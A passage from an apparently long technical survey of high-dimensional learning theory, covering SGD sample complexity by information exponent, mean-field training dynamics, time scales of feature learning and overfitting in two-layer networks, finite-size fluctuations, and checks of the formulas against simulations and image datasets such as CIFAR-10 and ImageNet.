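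Sampling noise increases the training time further. Each fresh sample adds a mean-zero error of order $\eta/d$ to the overlap, and over $T$ steps these errors add up to about $\eta\sqrt T/d$. This sum stays below the initial overlap of $1/\sqrt d$ only if the step size satisfies $\eta\lesssim\sqrt{d/T}$. Substituting the largest allowed step size into $T\approx d^{k/2}/\eta$ gives $T\approx d^{k-1}$.

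Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved that these orders are correct up to logarithmic factors. Since each step uses a new sample, they are also sample sizes:

| Information exponent | Example of $g(z)$ | Samples needed | At $d=1{,}000$, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z^3$ | $d$ | 1,000 |
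| 2 | $z^2$ | $d\log d$ | 6,900 |
| 3 | $z^3-3z$ | $d^2$ | 1 million |
| 4 | $h_4(z)$ | $d^3$ | 1 billion |

The lower bounds for $k\ge3$ assume that the step size shrinks as the noise argument requires. For any bounded step size, the same proof still rules out success with far fewer than $d^{k/2}$ samples.

Once the overlap is of order one, the rest of training takes only about $d$ further samples whatever the exponent, so for $k\ge2$ almost all of the data goes into the search. Ben Arous and colleagues illustrate this with $d=3{,}000$. From a random start, the target $z^3-3z$ took tens of millions of samples. From a start with overlap 0.5, both this target and $z^2$ took fewer than 1.5 million, and the runs stayed close to the limiting equation, while those from random starts did not. The initial overlap from a random start is roughly a normal variable divided by $\sqrt d$. For $k=3$ the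 time the drift needs is inversely proportional to this overlap, so a run that starts with a quarter of the overlap takes about four times as long. The error at a given moment of the search therefore varies between runs, however large $d$ is.

The usual order of limits, which sends $d$ to infinity first, fails for training from a random start. The limiting equations must start from a small positive overlap that does not depend on $d$. From there they correctly show that a number of samples proportional to $d$ is enough, but the chance that a random vector has such an overlap is exponentially small in $d$. Close to zero, the right limit is a random process. In their later limit theorems, Ben Arous and colleagues study the rescaled overlap $\sqrt d\,m$ in the example of estimating a direction from noisy matrices. The dynamics either pull the overlap back towards zero or push it away, with a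 sharp transition at a critical signal strength.

These results apply when the initial overlap is positive. The sign does not matter for even exponents, but for odd exponents a negative overlap drifts towards zero and gets stuck near it. The results also assume that gradient flow on the expected loss finds the target from any positive overlap, which can fail if the student's activation differs from the target's. For example, when the expected loss is $-m^2+m^4$ plus a constant, the overlap $m$ escapes from zero but stops at $1/\sqrt2$.

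The $d^{k-1}$ sample requirement comes from running SGD on fresh data with one sample per step, not from the target itself. As the last section described, two large gradient steps on the same batch found the direction of $z^3-3z$ with $n$ proportional to $d$.

### Long runs on reused data

Full-batch gradient descent has the same problem at the start. The mean-field equations for reused data treat the random starting weights in phase retrieval as exactly zero, and so predict that nothing happens. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* avoids this by assuming many more samples than dimensions, so that $\gamma$ tends to zero. The weights then stay close to those of gradient descent on the expected loss for Gaussian data, which two recursively defined numbers determine at each step. Up to logarithmic factors, the distance after $t$ steps is at most

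$$\frac{M_t}{\sqrt{\min(d,\,n/d)}}.$$

For $d=10{,}000$ and $n=10^8$ the denominator is 100. The inputs need independent entries but not Gaussian ones.

In general $M_t$ can grow like $c^t$ for some $c>1$, so the bound is useful for up to a small multiple of $\log d$ steps. Without further assumptions one can't hope for much more, because nonconvex gradient descent may diverge soon afterwards. If the idealised run on the expected loss converges, its progress controls $M_t$, and the approximation can hold until the end of training. The proof needs bounds on the smallest eigenvalues of certain averaged second-derivative matrices during the search. For phase retrieval, the result implies that gradient descent from a random start also converges for non-Gaussian inputs if $n$ is much larger than $d^2$. Experiments suggest that the input distribution may matter when there are fewer samples. When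 $n$ is proportional to $d$, it is not known under what conditions the mean-field equations stay valid for long times.

### Learning first and overfitting later

A network that leaves zero quickly may still change its behaviour much later. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Na_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

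with weight vectors of length one, trained in both layers by gradient flow on a fixed data set. The labels come from a single-index target plus noise. The target has information exponent 1, which removes the search phase. All output weights start at the same value $a_0$, and the first-layer weights start at random.

They first send $n$ and $d$ to infinity at a fixed width $N$, and then let $N$ grow while keeping the number of samples per first-layer weight, $n/(Nd)$, constant. In most of their plots it is 0.3, so the network has enough weights to fit the noise. By symmetry, every neuron ends up with the same output weight $a$ and the same overlap $v$ with the target direction. Training passes through three stages:

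| Time $t$ | Output weight $a$ | Overlap $v$ | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Rises | Falls | Negligible |
| Between 1 and $N$ | Drifts upwards | Drifts slowly | Roughly constant | Small but growing |
| Order $N$ and beyond | Order $\sqrt N$ | Order $1/\sqrt N$ | Rises | Order 1 |

For the first stage, the mean-field equations lose their memory as $N$ grows and reduce to two differential equations. With $\hat g(v)=\sum_kc_kg_kv^k$ and $h(q)=\sum_kc_k^2q^k$, and with a constant absorbed into the time,

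$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a(1-v^2)\big[\hat g'(v)-a\,v\,h'(v^2)\big],\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\hat g(v)-a\,h(v^2).$$

Training and test error are both equal to

$$\tau^2+\sum_{k\ge1}g_k^2-2a\,\hat g(v)+a^2h(v^2).$$

If the target function equals the activation, $a$ and $v$ tend to 1 and both errors tend to $\tau^2$. The network has then learned the target perfectly, even though it has more weights than samples.

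The network does not fit the noise at this stage because its output weights are too small. By a theorem of Peter Bartlett, the correlation that such a network can achieve with random labels is at most of order $a\sqrt{d/n}$, which here is of order $a/\sqrt N$. Fitting noise therefore requires $a$ to grow to order $\sqrt N$. When the labels are pure noise, the equations give $a\approx At/\sqrt N$ for some constant $A$ and times between $\sqrt N$ and $N$, so $a$ reaches order $\sqrt N$ after a time of order $N$.

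With a real target, the second stage appears as a correction to the first. Montanari and Urbani expand the solution in powers of $1/N$ and find

$$a(t)=a_{\text{first}}(t)+\frac{a_*\,t}{N}+\dots,\qquad a_*>0,$$

where $a_{\text{first}}$ solves the equations of the first stage. The overlap has a similar correction. For any fixed $t$ these corrections vanish as $N$ grows, but they increase linearly with time, and at $t$ of order $N$ they are as large as the leading term. This is the same failure as in the simple example at the start of the section, with the width as the size of the problem.

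In the third stage the training error goes to zero and the network loses the direction it had learned. When the target function equals the activation, numerical solutions show that the product $av$ stays near 1 as $a$ grows and $v$ shrinks. The linear part of the prediction depends on $av$ and survives. The part of degree $k$ depends on $av^k$ and disappears. The final test error is approximately

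$$\tau^2+\sum_{k\ge2}g_k^2+\frac{a^2}{N}\sum_{k\ge2}c_k^2.$$

The second term is the lowest error that models with fixed features can reach, and the third comes from the noise the network has fitted. In one example, the target function equals the activation, with $c_1^2=0.9$, $c_3^2=1/6$ and $\tau=0.3$. The test error is 0.09 at the end of the first stage, and the formula gives a value between 0.26 and 0.30 at the end of training.

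If the output weights start at order $\sqrt N$ instead, the network skips feature learning. Within a time of order $1/N$ it reaches the best linear predictor, plus the random output of its untrained nonlinear part. After that the neurons move only in directions unrelated to the target, and the training error falls but the test error does not improve. Good generalisation in this model therefore depends on both small initial output weights and early stopping. Since the overfitting time is proportional to $N$, a larger network with the same number of samples per weight starts to overfit later, which leaves more time to stop.

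### How much of the three-stage picture is proved

Montanari and Urbani treat the error on each training sample as a random function of the weights, and replace it with a Gaussian process with the same mean and covariance to make the equations tractable at large $N$. Celentano and colleagues had proved mean-field equations for networks of fixed width without this step, but their equations are harder to analyse as $N$ grows. Simulations of real networks trained by SGD with $d=200$ agree well with the Gaussian predictions.

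Two results hold for the original network. The first applies to activations and targets that do not change too steeply, and to activations that are bounded. With probability close to one, the output weights grow at most linearly and the gap at every time $t$ is at most

$$\frac{C\,(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt N}$$

for constants $C$ and $a_1$. Overfitting therefore cannot start before a time of order $N^{1/4}$. The second result, under slightly stronger conditions, shows that the network follows the two equations of the first stage up to a time of order $(\log N)^{1/3}$, with an error of order $N^\epsilon(1/\sqrt N+1/\sqrt d)$ for any small $\epsilon>0$.

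For $N=10{,}000$ and ignoring constants, these times are 10 and 2, while the predicted overfitting time is 10,000. All the results for the third stage depend on the Gaussian replacement, on extending the $1/N$ expansion to times where its corrections are no longer small, and on numerical solutions of the equations. Those solutions are consistent with an overfitting time proportional to $N$, but they cover too few widths to establish how quickly the transition happens once it starts.

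*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) finds a similar separation of times in diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise. It studies the regime where the weights barely move and the network acts like a kernel method. The network first learns the directions in which the data vary a lot, and the best stopping time is a constant multiple of $d$. Overfitting begins earlier when the kernel is more strongly nonlinear.

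### Forgetting without overfitting

A network can lose what it has learned even without reusing data. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) train the same kind of network on a fresh batch at every step, with batch size proportional to $d$. Taking $n$ and $d$ to infinity, and then $N$, gives the two equations of the first stage above. These equations include no overfitting, but for some targets $v$ rises and then slowly returns to zero.

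They explain this with two time scales. The overlap $v$ quickly reaches the value at which its own equation balances for the current $a$, and afterwards both move slowly along the curve of such balanced points. The direction of this slow movement decides the outcome. Expanding the equations for small $v$ gives

$$a\,v\approx\frac{g_1}{c_1},\qquad \frac{da}{dt}\approx-c_2\,g_2\,v^2.$$

If the quadratic coefficients of activation and target have the same sign, $a$ falls and $v$ grows. If they have opposite signs, $a$ grows like $t^{1/3}$ and $v$ shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$. In the second case, the network's quadratic part has the wrong sign because all neurons have the same positive output weight. The network removes that part and keeps the linear one by turning away from the target while increasing $a$, and its excess test error tends to that of the best linear predictor.

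Imai and colleagues find that a strong nonlinear term in the target promotes this forgetting, and that the initial size of the output weights can reduce it. They prove convergence to the two equations for any finite time. They assume the separation into fast and slow movement based on numerical solutions, and can justify it for small $v$. The identical starting values of the output weights also matter, because weights of both signs could represent a quadratic part of either sign.

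### Width proportional to dimension

Montanari and Urbani let $d$ go to infinity before $N$, so the width of their networks is always much smaller than the input dimension. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) let the width grow in proportion to $d$ and the number of samples in proportion to $d^2$. The activation is a centred square, and the labels come from another network of the same kind. Such a network depends on its weight matrix $W$ only through $Z=WW^\top$, so training amounts to recovering the labelling network's matrix $Z_\star$ from noisy linear measurements. The activation has information exponent 2, but $Z$ and $Z_\star$ have no negative eigenvalues and overlap substantially from the start, so training does not require a long search.

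The resulting equations again contain a memory term and noise that depends on past errors. They still describe a whole $d\times d$ matrix, which Martin and colleagues believe no finite set of numbers could replace. Martin and colleagues first replace the measurement matrices with Gaussian ones, then derive the equations with non-rigorous methods from physics. The predicted training and test errors should become exact as $d$ grows, over any fixed time horizon.

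They assume that training with a ridge penalty reaches a steady state in which the memory of early training fades. The late dynamics then reduce to the simpler problem of gradient flow towards a noisy version of $Z_\star$. They use this to calculate the final test error, its peak as the number of samples varies, and the width above which training reaches the global minimum. Simulations at $d=100$ support the results. Without a penalty, they can only conjecture how many samples are needed for perfect recovery.

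The assumption of fading memory can fail even in linear regression. With more weights than samples and no penalty, the response to an early push tends to $1-1/\gamma$ instead of zero, and Li and Goldenfeld identify this persistent memory as the distinguishing feature of the overparameterised phase. If training starts from random weights $w_0$, the final test error is higher by $(1-1/\gamma)\|w_0\|^2$ than if it starts from zero. A ridge penalty removes this dependence because it pulls the weights towards zero in the directions that the data do not constrain.

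### Better solutions that take longer to find

The starting point also determines the final solution in diagonal linear networks. In *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025) write each coefficient of a linear model as $(u_i^2-v_i^2)/2$ and start all the $u_i$ and $v_i$ at the same value $s$. The target is sparse, meaning most of its coefficients are zero.

With fewer samples than coefficients and no penalty, many solutions fit the data exactly. Gradient flow converges to the one that minimises a norm close to the sum of absolute values for small $s$ and to the Euclidean length for large $s$. A small initialisation therefore gives a sparser solution with a lower test error. But the training error decays like $e^{-2\kappa t}$, and $\kappa$ decreases with $s$, so the better solution takes longer to reach.

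A small initialisation also delays learning. With unlimited data, a coefficient with target value $\beta_i$ grows like $\frac{s^2}{2}e^{|\beta_i|t}$ and reaches its target after a time of about $2\log(1/s)/|\beta_i|$. For $s=0.01$, this time is about 9 when $\beta_i=1$ and 18 when $\beta_i=0.5$, so the network learns large coefficients before small ones. The $\log d$ in phase retrieval arises in the same way, with the small initial overlap playing the role of $s$.

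Late training can also help. With large initial weights and a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights, the network first behaves like an ordinary linear model, fitting the data but generalising poorly. At a time of about $2\log(s)/\lambda$ it switches to a sparse solution with a much lower test error, a late, sudden improvement known as grokking. Whether long training improves or damages a model thus depends on what changes slowly. Here the penalty gradually removes the effect of the large initial weights, whereas in Montanari and Urbani's network the output weights slowly grow until the network can fit noise.

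Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove their mean-field equations only up to a fixed time, and for a modified network that cuts off very large weights. To find the final solutions and convergence rates, they send $d$ to infinity first, look for fixed points of the equations and study small deviations from them. This assumes that the equations still describe a network of finite size when $t$ is large, which the theorem does not cover. In simulations with $d=500$, the final test errors and convergence rates agreed closely with the predictions.

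## Accuracy at finite size and on real data

Most of the theorems behind these formulas hold only in the limit and give no problem size at which the formulas become accurate. Researchers therefore check the formulas by simulation, usually in a few hundred to a few thousand dimensions, and the agreement is often very good. But some of the terms dropped in the proofs shrink so slowly that they would still matter at any size anyone could train.

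### Simulations at moderate size

Bordelon and Pehlevan ran gradient flow for linear regression with 1,000 weights and compared it with their mean-field equations. The response function, the eigenvalue density and the test error during training all followed the predicted curves.

The response function converges faster than the test error. It is an average over all the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$, and such averages vary between data sets only by order $1/n$. The test error also depends on the label noise and on how the target lies relative to the eigenvectors, so it varies by order $1/\sqrt n$. In the running example of one gradient step with $\eta=1$, with 1,000 weights and 2,000 samples, the excess test error of 0.625 has a standard deviation of 0.034 between runs, or about 5%. Reducing this to 1% takes 30,000 weights and 60,000 samples.

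Averaging over runs hides this variation. Ba and colleagues tested their predictions for trained features at $d=512$, averaging each point over 50 runs, which makes the random error about seven times smaller than in a single run. The averages lie close to the predicted curves for tanh networks with softplus and ReLU targets. They are also close in the early phase of a 50-step run with a ReLU network, which the theorem does not cover because ReLU is not odd. This is a good test of the formula for the mean, but a single training run can land further from the predicted curve than these averages do.

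Some theory curves are themselves computed partly at finite size. For the 50-step run, Ba and colleagues calculated some of the theory's inputs, such as the singular values of the weights, from finite matrices. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026), which studies diffusion models, gives a formula for the training error in the joint limit of dimension, features and samples, but computes its predicted test errors from large finite matrices, with Gaussian equivalents for the feature correlations. Agreement with such a curve supports the Gaussian replacement, but it is a weaker test of the limit because the theory and the experiment can share finite-size effects.

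Evaluating an exact limit can also introduce numerical error. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues found that the integral they used to compute their predicted curve for diagonal linear networks was very sensitive to a parameter of the numerical method. Their simulated SGD runs still converged to the curve as $d$ grew.

### Remainders that shrink slowly

Moniri and colleagues simulated a hidden-layer step of size $n^{0.29}\approx7.4$ at $n=1{,}000$ and found the two isolated singular values that the limit predicts. The table compares the terms that this limit discards with the errors of the one-step formula for linear regression. It omits all constants, as well as logarithms in the last two rows.

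| Error | Rate | $n=10^3$ | $n=10^6$ | Falls to 0.01 at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression: error in the mean | $1/n$ | 0.001 | 0.000001 | $n=100$ |
| Linear regression: variation between runs | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.03 | 0.001 | $n=10^4$ |
| Bound for the rank-one approximation of the first gradient | $\log^2n/\sqrt n$ | 1.5 | 0.19 | $n=2\times10^9$ |
| Mixed terms after a step of $n^{0.29}$ | $n^{-0.21}$ | 0.23 | 0.06 | $n=3\times10^9$ |
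| Cubic term after a step of $n^{0.29}$ | $n^{-0.13}$ | 0.41 | 0.17 | $n=2\times10^{15}$ |

The bound in the third row, from Ba and colleagues, gives no information when it exceeds 1, but it is pessimistic. The proof allows the largest output weight and the largest label to exceed their typical sizes by a factor of $\log n$, which is 6.9 for $n=1{,}000$, but the largest of a thousand normal numbers is typically about 3.4 times their standard deviation. Using 3.4 for both factors would lower the bound from 1.5 to 0.37.

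The published simulation avoids the theorem's limitation in the last row because ReLU has no cubic Hermite coefficient, so its cubic term is zero. The next term, of degree four, has relative size $n^{-0.34}$, or 0.10 at $n=1{,}000$. An activation with quadratic and cubic parts of similar strength would be a harder test.

Even with ReLU, the errors in the finite-network simulation fall gradually as the step size increases, without the sharp jumps seen in the limit. At $n=1{,}000$, exponents between the thresholds $1/4$ and $1/3$ correspond to step sizes between 5.6 and 10, and this range would not span a factor of ten until $n=10^{12}$. Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that convergence can be slow, and describe their results as consistent with the theory.

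It is also unclear which limit to compare a given experiment with. A step of 7.4 is $n^{0.29}$ for $n=1{,}000$, but it is also $0.33\sqrt N$ for $N=500$. If the step is treated as proportional to $\sqrt N$, the formulas of Cui and colleagues apply, and they keep every power of $\hat u\cdot x$. Both limits are correct, and only a simulation can determine which is more accurate at this size. I expect it to be the one that keeps more terms.

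Wen and colleagues showed that the usual Gaussian replacement can converge to the wrong test error when the numbers of samples and neurons grow like $d^2$, so a larger simulation would not remove the discrepancy.

### Random fluctuations around the limit

For networks whose width grows while the input dimension stays fixed, the distribution of the fluctuations can be calculated in some generality. In *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, Descours and Lacour (2026) study two-layer networks trained by SGD. They consider any quantity that depends smoothly on the distribution of the neurons' weights, such as the prediction on a given input or the loss. They prove that, at any fixed time, the difference between this quantity and its infinite-width value, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, tends to a normal variable.

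For many such quantities, including individual predictions, the variance has an explicit formula with two parts. One part comes from the random starting weights. The other comes from the random choice of training samples and is inversely proportional to the batch size. In principle, one could use this formula to compute an error bar for a prediction without training many networks. If the quantity is insensitive to small changes in the weights at the limit, the normal variable is zero and the fluctuations are smaller than $1/\sqrt N$. One example is the squared loss of a network that already fits a noiseless target perfectly. The theorem does not cover the proportional limit.

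In high dimensions, fluctuations matter most when the leading-order equation predicts no movement, as it does for the overlap $m$ with the target direction after a random start if the information exponent is 2 or more. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, magnifies this region by following $\tilde m=\sqrt d\,m$ during SGD with fresh data and steps of size $c/d$. If the length of the weight vector has settled at a fixed point, the limit is

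$$d\tilde m=-2\theta\,\tilde m\,dt+s\,dB,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times $c/d$, $B$ is Brownian motion and $\theta$ and $s$ are constants. With $\theta>0$ this is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards zero proportional to its distance from zero.

For information exponents of 3 or more, Rangriz proves that $\theta$ is positive. The overlap then stays of order $1/\sqrt d$, or around 0.01 for $d=10{,}000$, over any number of samples proportional to $d$. This is consistent with such targets needing many more samples than that.

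With information exponent 2, the sign of $\theta$ can vary. For phase retrieval with noisy labels, the equations give $\theta=6(q-1)$, where $q$ is the squared length of the weight vector's component perpendicular to the target. For very small steps, $q$ settles at $1/3$, so $\theta=-4$ and a small overlap grows like $e^{8t}$. Larger steps and noisier labels increase $q$. The equations imply that zero overlap becomes attracting at a stable value of $q$ only if the noise variance $\tau^2$ exceeds 4, which is twice the signal variance, and $c$ exceeds $1/(12+\tau^2)$. If $c$ is much larger, $q$ has no fixed point and grows without limit.

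This explains why single runs can differ so much from the leading-order curve. In the small-step case, reaching an overlap of order one from a starting value $\tilde m$ takes about $\frac18\log(\sqrt d/|\tilde m|)$ time units. A run that starts with a tenth of the typical overlap therefore learns about 0.29 time units later, whatever the dimension. This delay is half the typical escape time at $d=10{,}000$ and a quarter at $d=10^8$. Gheissari and Jagannath proved that these fluctuations can also depend on the input distribution.

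### A correction for training on reused data

*A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* (Panahi, 2026) proposes a way to improve the mean-field equations at finite size, for full-batch training on data from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Panahi proves that a slightly perturbed training run has exactly the same distribution as a simpler process at every finite $n$ and $d$. The simpler process has Gaussian noise and memory, like the mean-field equations, but its correlation and response functions are random. The perturbation vanishes as $n$ and $d$ grow. If the random functions also converge to deterministic ones, the usual equations follow for a fixed number of steps and sufficiently regular update rules.

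The difficulty at finite size is removing the perturbation. Part of it has strength $\sqrt{(1+z^2)/n}$, where $z$ is any real number, so that part would disappear at $z^2=-1$, which no real $z$ satisfies. Averages over the simpler process depend on $z$ only through $z^2$, and Panahi claims, without proof, that one can extend them to $z^2=-1$. In practice, one calculates an average $H$ at $z=0$ and $z=1$ and extrapolates linearly in $z^2$, which gives $2H(0)-H(1)$.

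The refinement starts from the mean-field solution, recalculates the correlation and response functions from random samples of that solution, and puts them back into the equations. The first correction changes a single run by order $1/\sqrt n$ and averages over runs by order $1/n$. Panahi expects $r$ rounds of refinement to leave an error of order $n^{-r}$.

In a test with a one-neuron classifier, $n=d=2{,}000$ and 100,000 runs, the variance predicted by one round of refinement was close to the measured variance for the softplus activation. The prediction was inaccurate for ReLU, perhaps because the kink at zero prevents the extension to $z^2=-1$. At this size the correction to the averages is tiny, so the refinement is mainly useful for predicting the spread between runs. Panahi warns that the corrections may stop being small, and the mean-field equations may fail, when the number of training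 steps or neurons grows in proportion to $n$.

### Formulas fed with measured covariances

Photographs strongly violate the assumption of uncorrelated inputs. Paquette and colleagues list the eigenvalues of several image data sets after standardising each pixel. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the 50,000 training images have 3,072 pixel values each. With uncorrelated Gaussian pixels, the largest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$ would be 2.8 times the smallest. In the data, the ratio is about 24 million. A formula based on the Marchenko–Pastur law therefore cannot be accurate here, and careful tests use the measured eigenvalues instead of that law.

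For linear models, the theory works well when it uses the measured covariance of the data. Paquette and colleagues took a million images of cars and planes from CIFAR-5m, a much larger set of CIFAR-10-like images produced by a generative model. They passed the images through random features, measured the covariance of the features over all the images, and put its eigenvalues into their Volterra equation. The solution matched the error of SGD with a step size of 0.8.

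*The High Line* (2024) contains a harder test, in which AdaGrad-Norm lowers the step size during training as the squared lengths of past gradients add up. The model was least squares on ReLU random features of greyscale images, labelled 0 for planes and 1 for cars. The theory assumes Gaussian data and uses each sample once, but with the measured covariance it closely matched the loss of a run that made several passes over the images. Because the run reused images, the experiment tests predictions of training error and gives no evidence about error on new images.

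Predicting the error on new images is harder, even for simple models. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) studies linear networks that learn to reproduce their input, and tests its formulas on CIFAR-10 images transformed to have identity covariance. The formula for the training loss applies directly to this experiment. The formula for the loss on new images also assumes that the covariance of the test images is a multiple of the identity, which is not true of a finite test set. Even if the CIFAR-10 test set were replaced by 10,000 Gaussian vectors of the same dimension, 3,072, with identity covariance, the eigenvalues of their sample covariance would range from about 0.2 to 2.4. Part of the remaining discrepancy therefore comes from the test set and not from the theory of training.

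### Predicting test error from the raw images

The strongest test on real data is due to Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. In kernel regression, the similarity function, or kernel, has eigenfunctions that play the role of the eigenvectors in linear regression. Given their eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and the coefficients $b_j$ of the target, an established formula gives the typical test error. Without an explicit ridge penalty, it uses the effective penalty $\kappa$ of linear regression with more weights than samples, calculated with the $\lambda_j$ in place of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$:

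$$E_{\text{test}}\approx\frac{\sum_jb_j^2\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_j+\kappa}\right)^2+\tau^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_j\left(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa}\right)^2}.$$

For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, this reproduces the errors at convergence on both sides of $\gamma=1$. For images, people previously had to build a large kernel matrix and compute its eigenvalues to find the $\lambda_j$.

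Karkada and colleagues replace that calculation with a guess, for kernels that do not change when all inputs rotate together. Let $z_i$ be the $i$-th principal component of the images, scaled to variance one, and $s_i$ its original variance. They take the eigenfunctions to be products of Hermite polynomials, $h_{k_1}(z_1)h_{k_2}(z_2)\cdots$, with eigenvalues

$$c_\ell\,s_1^{k_1}s_2^{k_2}\cdots,\qquad \ell=k_1+k_2+\dots,$$

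where $c_\ell$ depends only on the kernel and the typical length of an input. For a Gaussian kernel of width one, all the $c_\ell$ are equal. If the two largest variances are 0.5 and 0.1, the quadratic function $h_2(z_1)$ has eigenvalue $0.25c_\ell$ and the linear function $z_2$ only $0.1c_\ell$, so the kernel learns the quadratic function from fewer samples. With equal variances of $1/d$, all the linear functions would come first. The rule that fixed features can learn only linear functions from order-$d$ samples thus depends on the inputs having no strongly preferred directions.

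Karkada and colleagues predicted test error as a function of sample size on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet from the covariance of the images and the Hermite coefficients of the target. They accurately predicted the number of samples needed to learn polynomial targets on ImageNet images, including the constant factor. They prove their guess about the eigenfunctions only for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, and say it may hold well or poorly in any given setting. Predictions for real tasks also need labelled images, because the target's coefficients have to come from the true labels.

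They also trained multilayer networks that learn their own features, and these networks learned the Hermite polynomials of CIFAR-5m images in the order that the kernel theory predicts. The experiment tested the order of learning, not the test error values that the formulas predict for kernels.
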